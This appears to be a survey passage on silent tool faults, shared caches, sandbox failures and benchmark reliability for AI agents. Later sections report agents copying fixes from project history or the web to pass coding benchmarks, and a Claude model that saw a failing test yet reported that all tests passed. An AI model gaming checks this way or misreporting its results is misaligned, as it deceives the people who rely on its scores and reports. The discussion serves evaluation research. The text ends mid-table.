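With SilentGuard, agents mostly recovered instead of abstaining on nine real services whose documentation contained one wrong filter name. Without a guard, the open models gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs and correct ones in 3.5%. With SilentGuard, they gave wrong answers in 21.3% of runs and correct ones in 69.5%.

The parameter list accounts for this result. SilentGuard rejected the unknown filter name and listed the allowed ones, so the agent could correct its request. This check alone did just as well, with 21.0% wrong. It replaced a silent fault with an explicit error and a clear remedy, which agents handle much better.

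The parameter check worked less well for services that put filters inside a search phrase, because the published parameters don't list those filters. On NCBI's gene database, 57% of answers remained wrong, compared with none on ChEMBL. The check also can't detect a bad value for a valid parameter. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave the wrong date format, every answer was still wrong with the check. Changing the date to see whether the count changed reduced the share of wrong answers to 20.0%, but 77.1% of runs then ended without a number.

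### Who should decide what to do with a suspect result

Dip and colleagues argue for taking the decision away from the model, whereas Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, argue for giving the model advice. Their program learns rules from fault-free runs, for example that prices are always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the agent still sees the result, along with a note that names the problem and lists other tools for the same step.

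On ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, these notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, notes without the list of tools gave no improvement, which suggests that the agents mainly needed to know what else to try. Panthi and Abdelfattah prefer advice because the agent can still take any action after a false alarm. False alarms can still mislead the agent, though, and on 114 tasks without faults, the notes turned five failed runs into successes and five successful runs into failures.

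The same method left 72.2% of answers wrong in the catalogue test by Dip and colleagues. This is little evidence of whether advice works, because the learned rules flagged only 3.5% of the runs with faults, as a wrong count looks like a correct one. Blocking the flagged results still left 70.9% of answers wrong.

The two groups also agree more than their conclusions suggest. SilentGuard withholds a number only if it fails an exact check, and gives a warning if the number breaks a rule learned from examples. When Dip and colleagues tested learned rules on ToolMaze, agents completed 32.1% of tasks when results that broke the rules were withheld and 33.5% when they came with a warning. Withholding seems best when the check is reliable and the agent has no other source, while a warning seems better when the check is uncertain or the agent has another tool to try.

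The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built takes a middle position, since it lets an agent revise a rejected answer. An early version, in which a language model alone decided which answers to reject, shows the danger of enforcing an unreliable verdict. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that prompting agents to be sceptical helped only modestly. They also found that agents that hedged more in their first step were more likely to fail, so cautious wording is not a sign that an agent will reject bad evidence.

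An agent may still answer when a tool withholds a result. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant pages from a search index and had the tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5 then abstained on 83.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 24.4% when the tool returned irrelevant passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on only 3.2% and usually answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the questions, so a blanket rule against answering from memory would have discarded some correct answers.

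SilentGuard avoids this problem by also checking the final answer. This is feasible for a count because the harness can match it to a particular query. A written summary can't be matched as simply, so a harness that withholds a bad search result may still receive a confident summary based on the model's memory.

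## Outdated data and shared caches

SilentGuard's count check can't detect outdated records, because last month's counts add up just as well as today's. Outdated data can reach an agent in several ways:

- A cache returns a stored reply after the original has changed.
- A service reads from one of several copies of its database, called replicas, before a recent change has reached that copy.
- A search tool uses an index that someone built in January to answer a question about March.
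- An agent changes a record and reads it again at once, from a replica that doesn't have the change yet.

Outdated results are hard to spot because they have the right form and used to be true. Mazumder and Lia asked five agents for India's current population and had the tool return the 2011 census figure, about 1.21 billion, instead of a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Three agents reported the old number as current, even though the tool's reply included the year. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopt plausible wrong values far more often than absurd ones, and outdated values are among the most plausible.

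### How long a copy stays correct

In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) separated outdated answers from other mistakes. They simulated a company's software licences, users, prices and contracts, and logged every change. A wrong answer counted as a freshness error if it had been right when the system last copied the data behind it. One agent answered 180 questions from such copies. In one setting, the system refreshed the copies every 1, 7 or 30 days, depending on the type of data, and in the other it never refreshed them.

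| Time since the cache was first filled | Freshness errors with refreshes | Freshness errors without refreshes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 | 7 |
| 28 days | 4 | 45 |

After 28 days, the agent answered 65.0% of questions correctly with refreshes and 36.7% without them. Ten agents reading the same copies would all have received the same outdated values.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk of errors depends on the time between refreshes multiplied by how often the data change. The copies of contract terms were 29 days old in both settings but caused no errors after 28 days, because contracts rarely changed. Prices caused all four errors that remained with refreshes, even though the system refreshed them weekly.

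### How one bad reply reaches ten agents

A shared cache can also spread a reply that was wrong from the start. Suppose the catalogue service's language bug has been fixed, and the service normally returns the correct count of 137.

1. The first agent asks for the number of Portuguese records from before 1950. The harness combines the tool's name and arguments into a key, the label under which the cache stores a reply, and finds no entry for it.
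2. The harness calls the service, which has just restarted and loaded only some of its records. The service returns 52.
3. The harness stores 52 for one hour and passes it to the agent.
4. A few seconds later, the service finishes loading and would now return 137.
5. The other nine agents send the same query, and the harness gives them 52 without calling the service. An agent that doubts the number and repeats the query gets 52 again.

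The fault in the service was transient, but the cache has made it persistent for an hour and extended it to the whole batch.

Suppose a call returns a wrong result 2% of the time, independently of other calls. If ten agents call separately, the probability that all ten get a wrong result is 0.02^10, or about 1 in 10^17. If they all use the first agent's result, the probability is 2%. The average error rate is 2% in both cases.

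The risk also grows with the number of queries. Suppose all ten agents need the same 20 results, and any wrong result makes an attempt fail. If each attempt fails 33% of the time, with or without the cache, then switching from separate calls to a shared cache raises the chance that all ten fail together from about 1 in 60,000 to 33%.

Agents share a cache entry only if their queries match, which is common even among unrelated users. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed 141,376 sessions from one day's use of a search agent. Only 27% of the distinct queries appeared in more than one session, but these made up 67.3% of all searches. Keeping results in a cache for ten minutes would have saved 27 hours of search time, which is a strong incentive to share.

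### Shared results in training

Developers also share tool results when they train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each task and learns from the more successful ones. To make tool calls more stable and cheaper, *ModalSearcher* (2026) caches results within each group of attempts, so attempts that send the same query get the same reply. Identical replies also make comparisons between attempts fairer, but they remove some of the independence that makes extra attempts useful.

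Other projects share results more widely. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) recorded tool outputs from five runs per example before training began, so training needed no live tool calls, and the time per example fell from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave training programs on many machines a shared search cache. The cache stores only successful replies, sends new queries to the live web, and is refreshed periodically. Stored and live replies have the same format, so the agent has no obvious way to tell them apart.

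### Cached errors and incomplete keys

If a cache stores an error message, a brief outage can block every later attempt. *MTA-Agent* (2026) describes a filter against this. It rejects replies that are empty, are shorter than 10 characters, or contain phrases such as "rate limit exceeded" or "no search results found".

The filter can't recognise a silent fault. A reply of "52 records found" would pass and stay in the cache even if a later call returned 137, because the cache keeps the first valid reply for each key and discards later ones.

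An incomplete cache key can make the cache return a result that is correct for a different query. If the catalogue key contained the date but not the language, an agent asking about Spanish records could receive the Portuguese count.

A cache can also return outdated data because it ignores what happened earlier in the run. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. Both reads use the same command, so a cache that matches only on the command returns the old text the second time.

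Their system avoids this by storing results in a tree of command sequences. It returns a stored result only if the agent's entire sequence of earlier calls matches. If only the beginning matches, the system runs the remaining commands in a copy of the sandbox saved at that point. If it has no saved copy, it runs the whole sequence in a new sandbox.

On average, the cache supplied 14% to 25% of results for command-line tasks, 33% for database queries and 64% for video questions. It made the median tool call on command-line tasks up to 6.9 times faster, and training rewards were about the same as without it.

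Reusing stored results when two runs have the same command history assumes that the same commands always have the same effect. If a network problem interrupted a download in the first run, a second run with the same history could receive the stored failure. An outside website or database may also have changed since the first run, even if the histories match.

Some caches accept approximate matches. When *QUEST* (2026) has no stored results for a query, it can return those of a sufficiently similar one. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) tested approximate matching on 20 deliberately difficult pairs of questions, like asking for the price of an iPhone 16 and of an iPhone 16 Pro. A cache that relied on similarity alone would have reused the stored answer in all 20 cases. Adding a check that both questions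 named the same things blocked 15 of them.

### Why retries don't fix outdated data

Mazumder and Lia's test system, AgentCheck, isolates the effect of a fault by replaying stored replies. It first runs an agent with working tools and records every reply. In a second run, it replays those replies but alters one, using one of 12 types of fault. A third run repeats the fault but adds a possible remedy, such as automatic retries.

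The table shows how many of ten scenarios Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the five agents, passed for three of the faults.

| Fault | No remedy | Retries | All remedies combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated data | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With outdated data, Llama passed three or four scenarios no matter which remedy the researchers used. The other agents did only slightly better, passing five or six without a remedy.

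Retries worked for the first two faults because AgentCheck altered only one call, so the next call got the normal reply. Retrying would not fix a real lack of permission. The harness's retry code is triggered by error messages, and an outdated reply doesn't contain one, so the harness didn't make a second call, which would probably have returned the current value in this test. With a real shared cache, even a deliberate retry would return the same entry until it expired.

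### When agents change the data

Agents that write to a shared system can make each other's information outdated. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated two such problems, along with timeouts and partly completed actions.

- **Delayed visibility:** An action succeeds, but a check made straight afterwards reads old data. The agent concludes that the action failed and may repeat it.
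- **Stale conflict:** An agent reads a record and plans a change, but another agent alters the record first. The planned action then fails because it was based on the old version.

In one task, an agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The basic agent retried after any error, while the improved version first checked whether the action had taken effect and retried only if it hadn't. At the highest fault rate, the check raised task success from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%, with 25 runs per version. The researchers introduced all the faults together, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from handling outdated data.

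Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the check can read outdated data, which may explain some of the remaining duplicates. Their system also labels each request so that the service can ignore repeats. Because the label includes the agent's identity, it would not stop five parallel agents from each sending the same customer a welcome message.

A conflict can also go unnoticed. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on one Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers. The first agent had to replace a faulty container image in several services, and the second had to create a test copy of one of those services.

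The first agent listed the services that used the faulty image before the second agent created a copy of one. The second agent read the image's name after 4.5 seconds and used it for the copy at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, the first agent repaired the services on its list, which did not include the copy. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty image. The second agent's conversation acted like a cache without an expiry time, because it still contained the old value after the original changed.

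On ten sets of tasks with conflicts like this, agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials. Locking data until an agent finished was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another. Restarting agents after conflicts was slower than running them in turn and cost 83% more. Lyu and colleagues' system notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets it repair the affected part of its plan. It was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and cost 15% more, with nearly the same share of correct results.

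*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that uses version numbers for files. If an agent tries to write to a file that has changed since it last read it, the system rejects the write and shows what changed, so the fault doesn't go unnoticed.

### Timestamps and expiry times

A timestamp on each stored reply is easy to add, but agents may ignore it, as three of the five did with the census year. A harness can instead reject replies older than a set limit. The timestamp must show when the data were last correct, because a reply that arrived a second ago may still come from an outdated replica.

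An expiry time limits how long a cache can return an entry, and the right limit depends on the content. Mansoor and colleagues downloaded web pages repeatedly over a week and estimated the half-life of each kind of page, which is the time it takes for half the pages of that kind to change. If h is the half-life, the probability that a page has changed after time t is 1 − 2^(−t/h).

| Content | Half-life | Changed within one hour | Expiry time for a 5% chance of change |
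|---|---|---|---|
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 21% | 13 minutes |
| Financial facts and news | 15 hours | 4.5% | 67 minutes |
| Company facts and policies | 16 days | 0.2% | 28 hours |
| History and definitions | 22 days | 0.1% | 39 hours |

The risk of a wrong answer is lower than these figures suggest, since only about a third of the changes affected the answer to the question. The alternative of asking a website whether a page has changed is slow, at 565 milliseconds per request on average, and only 11.3% of servers confirmed that a page was unchanged.

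In *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a language model chose the expiry times. By default, the system never stores commands such as sending a message, keeps calculations for five minutes and keeps stable facts for an hour. The model chose the right time for 46 of 50 calls. On a film recommendation task, the cache cut the average time from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds.

Shorter cache expiry times mean more calls, and they don't help much when the first reply is already wrong. A ten-minute limit does not protect a batch that finishes in five minutes.

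### Bypassing the cache or using a second source

A harness can protect against a bad first reply by letting one agent bypass the cache. If each call returns a wrong result 2% of the time and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten agents get a wrong result falls from 2% to 0.04%. This takes two calls per query, compared with one when all ten agents share the cache and ten when there is no cache.

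When ten agents share an outdated cached reply, having one of them bypass the cache is enough if an automatic check can recognise the one correct attempt. In a majority vote, that attempt would lose nine to one. The harness could instead compare the cached and fresh replies before the vote and investigate if they differ, though a difference may only mean that the data have changed. Bypassing the cache doesn't help if the service itself reads from an old index or a lagging replica.

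A second source can help in that case if it has its own database, not just its own cache, but it requires another call. According to Zhai and colleagues, a typical web search costs about $5 per 1,000 calls and takes 0.7 to 2 seconds. If the sources disagree, the harness needs a way to determine which one is more recent.

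## Sandbox faults that make every attempt fail

An agent that gets a wrong search result can still doubt it or look elsewhere, but it may have no way to finish the task if its sandbox lacks a package or shuts down mid-command.

| Fault | What happens | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | The system kills a process or a whole container that uses too much memory | Settings, or other attempts on the same machine |
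| Missing or mismatched package | A program fails to start or stops with an error | Container image |
| Blocked network access | Downloads and requests to outside services fail | Settings |
| Timeout | The harness stops a command or the whole attempt | Settings, or a slow machine |
| Overloaded server | Sandboxes start late, respond slowly or crash | Many attempts running at once |

A package missing from the image affects every attempt, no matter how many run, but an overload may appear only when many attempts start together.

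Running more attempts in parallel can therefore make all of them fail. Suppose each attempt must download 2 gigabytes of software within a ten-minute limit, over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second. A single attempt finishes the download in 16 seconds. If 32 attempts share the connection, each takes 512 seconds and has 88 seconds left for the task. With 40 attempts, the download alone takes 640 seconds, so they all fail.

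In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) report that running several tasks on one machine in their own tests split the bandwidth between them. This slowed the downloads that nearly every task needed and left agents less time to work.

Training runs put far more load on sandboxes. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a peak of 11,858 simultaneous sandboxes on Amazon's service, and warn that bursts of thousands of requests can overwhelm the services a cluster shares. Their system spaces out requests and checks that each sandbox is ready before an agent uses it. A single fault in a sandbox service can affect many training and test runs. According to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), one platform ran all the sandboxes for training and testing DeepSeek's models from V3.2 to V4.1.

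The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that about 16% of a sample of early training runs contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. At peak times the disks were about 95% full and the system was deleting old files almost continuously, so 6% to 7% of all runs timed out. Some sandboxes also started with the wrong system settings, which caused the programs that checked the agents' work to give wrong verdicts.

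### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how memory and processor limits affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its engineers had noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

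The cause was the way Anthropic's system enforced the benchmark's recommended resources. Container software uses two values, the amount it reserves for a container and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's system had set both to the recommended amount, so a task with 2 gigabytes of memory would end if an installation briefly needed 2.1. The official leaderboard used a provider that tolerated short spikes.

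The engineers ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

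Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly absorbed short spikes in demand. Infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so avoided errors can explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory, so the extra resources had made the tasks easier.

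In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some AI models begin by installing several large data science packages. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

A memory limit can block one method without blocking the task. If an agent chose a method that uses less memory in 5% of its attempts, and that method always worked, ten parallel attempts would have a 40% chance of at least one success. Adding a model that prefers this method would help much more than adding more runs of the first model. The catalogue bug was different because every model that sent the query received the same wrong count.

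Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved amount and the kill limit separately, with a gap large enough to absorb spikes but small enough that scores at the two levels don't differ noticeably. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met both conditions. The right multiple will vary between benchmarks. On 227 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software projects, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

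These effects can be larger than the gaps between leading models, so Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

### Time limits

Gupta and colleagues removed the memory limits and the agents' time limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Across the 13 models they tested both ways, the average success rate rose by 5.6 points, but the gain ranged from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2. Most of the gain came from a few tasks, such as training an image classifier, where agents repeatedly ran out of time under the limits but could reliably solve the task without them.

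A limit can therefore also change how models compare. With limits, GPT-5.3 scored 75.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.9%. Without them, Opus scored 83.1% and GPT-5.3 scored 80.7%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but someone who tested under only one setting wouldn't see that the order might depend on it.

A time limit also counts delays that the agent can't control, such as slow replies from the model's server, retries and downloads. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its API, though it did not measure the effect.

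Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also fixed instructions, environments or checks in 19 tasks.

### Tasks that no attempt can pass

Some benchmark tasks fail even when the agent solves them correctly. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks, and an attempt passes if the corrected program passes a set of tests. Gupta and colleagues name two tasks from the astronomy library Astropy where correct fixes fail because of inconsistencies in the test environment. Some tasks from the Requests library sometimes fail because their tests contact outside websites that don't always respond.

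On SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 tasks, three tasks failed every time when Gupta and colleagues ran them on Amazon's container service, because of conflicts with that environment. A correct solution that passes on one cloud service therefore doesn't prove that the task works on another. (Some of the benchmark's containers had the opposite problem, since they left the solution where an agent could find it.)

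Extra attempts can't overcome faults like these. Let c be the share of tasks that no attempt can pass. Those tasks contribute zero to the average pass@k, and each of the others contributes at most one, so

average pass@k ≤ 1 − c

for any number of attempts. If 5% of tasks are broken and an attempt at any other task succeeds 60% of the time, one attempt per task gives an average of 57%, ten give 94.99%, and a thousand give 95%.

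The ceiling resembles the earlier limit of 1 − q, but q was the chance that a fault was present during a given batch, so a new batch on another day might avoid it, as with the unresponsive websites. The tasks counted in c stay broken until someone repairs them or moves them to an environment where they work.

For SWE-Bench-Pro on Amazon's service, c is at least 3/731, or 0.41%. This hardly matters for a model that scores 50%, but matters more as scores approach the maximum. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.0 averaged 96.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves about 17 failed tasks per run, and two of those could be the Astropy tasks.

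### Eleven failures in a row

The program that evaluates an agent's work can fail in the same way as the agent's sandbox. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes automated research at Amazon in which an agent repeatedly changed how a book recommendation model was trained, ran the experiment and kept the changes that improved the score.

In one run of 30 iterations, 11 in a row produced no score because the evaluator couldn't process a batch of book identifiers ten times the normal size within its 600-second limit. The failures continued until a person intervened. Since an iteration in this system took between 6 and 52 minutes, the fault may have wasted between about one and nine and a half hours.

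The iterations ran one after another rather than in parallel, but they depended on the same evaluator. Parallel attempts with the same batch size would have hit the same limit sooner and all at once.

Iterations of a second system took 9 to 19 hours, and infrastructure problems spoiled 18% of them. In one case, a bug sent 70 million pieces of text to a single graphics processor, which worked on them for more than ten hours while the others sat idle. Chandran and colleagues then added a second agent that repaired such mistakes in the code before each experiment, and it later caught the same kind of bug. They consider this review worthwhile for experiments that use a lot of compute, but consider it enough to undo a failed change afterwards for those that use little.

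### What false failures teach a model

In reinforcement learning, a failed attempt also affects the model's later behaviour. A common method scores each attempt against the others at the same task. An attempt's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

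Suppose eight attempts at a task each score 1 for success or 0 for failure. Four succeed, one fails because the agent made a mistake, and the other three fail because a server was overloaded.

| | Killed runs count as failures | Killed runs set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Advantage of each success | +1 | +0.5 |
| Advantage of the real failure | −1 | −2 |
| Advantage of each killed run | −1 | None |

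If the killed runs count as failures, training discourages everything the agent did in them, including steps that might have led to success. It also penalizes the real mistake too lightly, because it is only one of four apparent failures. Developers have to remove the killed runs before calculating the average. If they remove them afterwards, the killed runs no longer affect training directly, but they still distort the advantages of the other five.

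If the server kills all eight attempts, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Excluding the runs would not help. The fault wastes computing time, but in this method a fault that ruins only part of a group can teach the model something false. If four attempts succeeded and the server killed the other four, counting the killed runs as failures would create a difference between the two sets that did not exist.

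Setting runs aside has a cost too, because smaller groups are less likely to contain both a success and a failure. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the probability of such a mixed group as

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts. For a hard task with p = 0.05, the probability is 34% with eight attempts but only 23% with five. Replacing the killed runs with new ones would restore the original chance, provided that the server has recovered.

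*ClawGym II* (2026) describes a system that discards runs with explicit sandbox failures, such as a sandbox that doesn't start. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes one that retries a run if it hits one of a fixed list of system errors, and attributes every other failure to the model. Its developers point out that if every run with a system error scored zero, a broken compiler would look like a lasting weakness of the model.

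Benchmarks may need the opposite rule. Gupta and colleagues counted every failure against the model, including those caused by infrastructure, because excluding runs can inflate a score. The score then measures the model together with the system it ran on.

### The AppWorld study

Pu and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to operate nine simulated applications. Their early training runs levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed, because the environment was becoming corrupted without producing any error message. After they stabilised it, comparable runs reached 73% to 74%.

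The stabilised environment limited the memory of each worker (a server process that runs the agents' code), restarted unhealthy workers, and kept the data of simultaneous attempts separate. The system also removed attempts affected by server faults before scoring, so they no longer counted as failures.

The difference of 26 to 27 points is larger than the effect of any single change to the training method that Pu and colleagues tested. The largest of those effects was a drop of 17.4 points, and reducing the group from 32 attempts to 8 caused a drop of 16.4. But the early and later runs were only similar, not identical, so comparing them wasn't a controlled experiment. Pu and colleagues also can't tell how much of the improvement came from fewer false failures and how much from fewer lost attempts.

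Whether the system removes an attempt depends on what caused the fault. If an agent writes an endless loop or uses up its own memory, the attempt fails and scores zero. If the server crashes or another attempt on the same worker uses up the memory, the system removes the attempt.

This distinction is hard to apply when agents can run any code they like. Suppose two attempts share a worker with 8 gigabytes of memory. The first uses 7, the second requests 1.5, and the worker crashes. The second attempt's request triggered the crash, but the first had left only 1 gigabyte free. Separate memory limits for each attempt would settle this case, but not one in which an agent's code damages the server process itself.

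If the system attributes a server fault to an agent, it adds a false failure to training. If it instead attributes an agent's crash to the server and sets the run aside, it removes a real failure and makes the group look better than it was. This could also weaken the pressure on the model to avoid crashes, because the run doesn't receive the negative advantage of an ordinary failure.

Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is rough and that they know of no exact method. They didn't record how many attempts the system set aside, so nobody can check how much the results depend on the rule.

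### When an agent takes a fault for part of the task

Quarantine works only if the system recognises the fault, and it might not. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted an out-of-memory error into a coding agent's sandbox, and the agent received the error message like any other output. The agent concluded that the program it was working on used too much memory, changed its next step accordingly, and did not find the real bug.

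This fault produced a visible error, but the agent misread its cause. Such a run can finish and receive an ordinary score of zero, with no crash to mark it for removal. If a shared server sent the same message to eight attempts, several agents might investigate the same nonexistent memory problem, and their agreement would make it look real.

Even rare faults can reach many attempts when tasks are long. In another experiment, Zhou, Hu and colleagues inserted faults with a probability of 0.5%, and about 9% of runs encountered one. If that probability applies to each step, this implies runs of about 19 steps, since 1 − 0.995^19 is 9.1%. The faults visibly affected the model's results during training.

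When a sandbox crashes, the usual response is to restart the attempt, which is slow when the median attempt takes almost eight minutes. Repeating only the interrupted command is risky because part of it may already have taken effect. Belayer saves copies of the sandbox's files and running processes, along with the agent's conversation up to that point. After a crash, it restores the latest copy and the agent chooses its next action again. Recovery was 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as with the conventional method.

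This protects against crashes that the system detects, and Zhou, Hu and colleagues exclude silent data corruption from its scope. It also can't repair a faulty image.

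## Sandbox faults that let attempts pass without solving the task

A sandbox fault can also raise a score by causing spurious successes, in which an attempt passes although the agent did not solve the task as intended. This can happen in several ways:

- The container holds the solution, or a file that reveals it.
- The tests run an old installed copy of the program instead of the code that the agent edited.
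- An earlier run left something useful behind, such as the Git history in Anthropic's internal tests.

Badly written tests are a different fault. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) found that 32.7% of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped a known crash still failed a test written by the project's developers.

### Fixes left in the project history

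Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that developers have already fixed. The agent receives the project as it stood before the fix, but the container's Git history may still include later versions. An agent that searches this history can find the developers' fix and copy it, and the tests pass because the fix is correct.

Gupta and colleagues found such records in the public SWE-Bench-Pro containers. They ran 13 models in the original containers and in cleaned ones, which had the same working files but no later history. The agents had no internet access, so they could not find the fixes online.

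| Model | Original containers | Cleaned containers | Difference (points) | Tasks solved after opening the exact fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 | 0.65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 | 0.21% |

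None of the other eight models lost more than 1.2 points. Cleaning the containers moved Opus 4.6 from third place to eighth, behind its predecessor Opus 4.5.

The last column is a lower bound on copying, because it doesn't count agents that found the same change elsewhere in the history, such as in a later release. But an agent that opened the fix might have solved the task anyway, which may be why GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than expected from its 5.33%.

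The effect also depends on how the agent behaves. In a separate test of four Qwen models, Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4 points when Gupta and colleagues cleaned the containers, while Qwen3.6 27B lost only 1.7. But Qwen3.6 27B's score in the original containers rose from 51.4% to 66.8% when the prompt included an instruction to consult the project history before editing. Parallel attempts usually share a prompt, so one such instruction can make an occasional shortcut common among them.

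Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, published in 2026 by the code editor company Cursor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-Bench-Pro when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the vendor's study does not favor its own product.

Much of Opus 4.8's drop probably came from the internet restriction. An automated reviewer found that the agent had looked up the fix on the public web in 57% of its runs and taken it from the local history in 9%. Only the presence of the fix in the local history is a sandbox fault.

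A model may copy the fix for a task it could have solved itself. Jain reports that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs retrieved the fix, or about 55 of every 100 tasks. The score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions, so if they did not affect the other runs, the agent could still solve about three quarters of those 55 tasks.

Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's test and almost seven in the other study. The two studies used different harnesses, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. For example, agents tried more shortcuts when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

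### A model that did not benefit

Access to a project's history doesn't always raise a model's score. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and blocked the commands that display this history. When they later allowed those commands on SWE-bench Verified, the model's score fell from 57.8% to 57.0% for an early version and from 61.4% to 58.4% for the final version.

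Their explanation is that the model had never learned to use these shortcuts, because the environment had blocked them throughout training. The final version tried to find a fix in the history on 28 tasks and solved 57% of them, slightly below its average. The first drop is four tasks out of 500 and the second is 15, so chance may explain some or all of the difference.

Training in leaky containers could have the opposite effect. Suppose one of eight attempts copies the fix and passes, while the other seven fail without copying it. With the advantage formula used for false failures, the attempt that copied gets an advantage of +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. Training would strongly encourage copying.

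### Tests that run the wrong copy of a program

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewed 3,810 attempts that had passed their benchmarks' checks. One involved Ansible, a Python program for managing computers. The container held both the Ansible source files that the agent had to edit and an older installed copy of the package. Python loads the first match it finds in a list of folders, so the same test can run either copy, depending on the settings.

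When Claude Opus 4.5 had Python load the edited files, a test failed, and the agent recognised that its own change was the cause. The tests passed only when Python loaded the old package. The agent decided this was good enough and reported that all tests passed.

Luo and colleagues blame the agent because it knew about the failure. But if the default settings loaded the old package, an agent that ran the tests only once would have seen them pass and had no reason to doubt the result. Even an edit that broke Ansible completely would then appear to work in every attempt.

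One of Cursor's tests, which involved a 2019 bug in the data-processing tool jq, had the opposite mismatch. The container had a newer version of jq that already included the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that the developers had solved the problem and started looking for their solution.

### How extra attempts increase the risk

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing without solving the task, the chance that at least one of ten attempts does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A rule that accepts any passing attempt may then select one that didn't solve the task.

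How much this matters depends on how often the agent can really solve the task. The table assumes the rule accepts the first passing attempt out of ten.

| Chance of a genuine solution per attempt | At least one of ten attempts passes | Chance that an accepted pass is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 100% |
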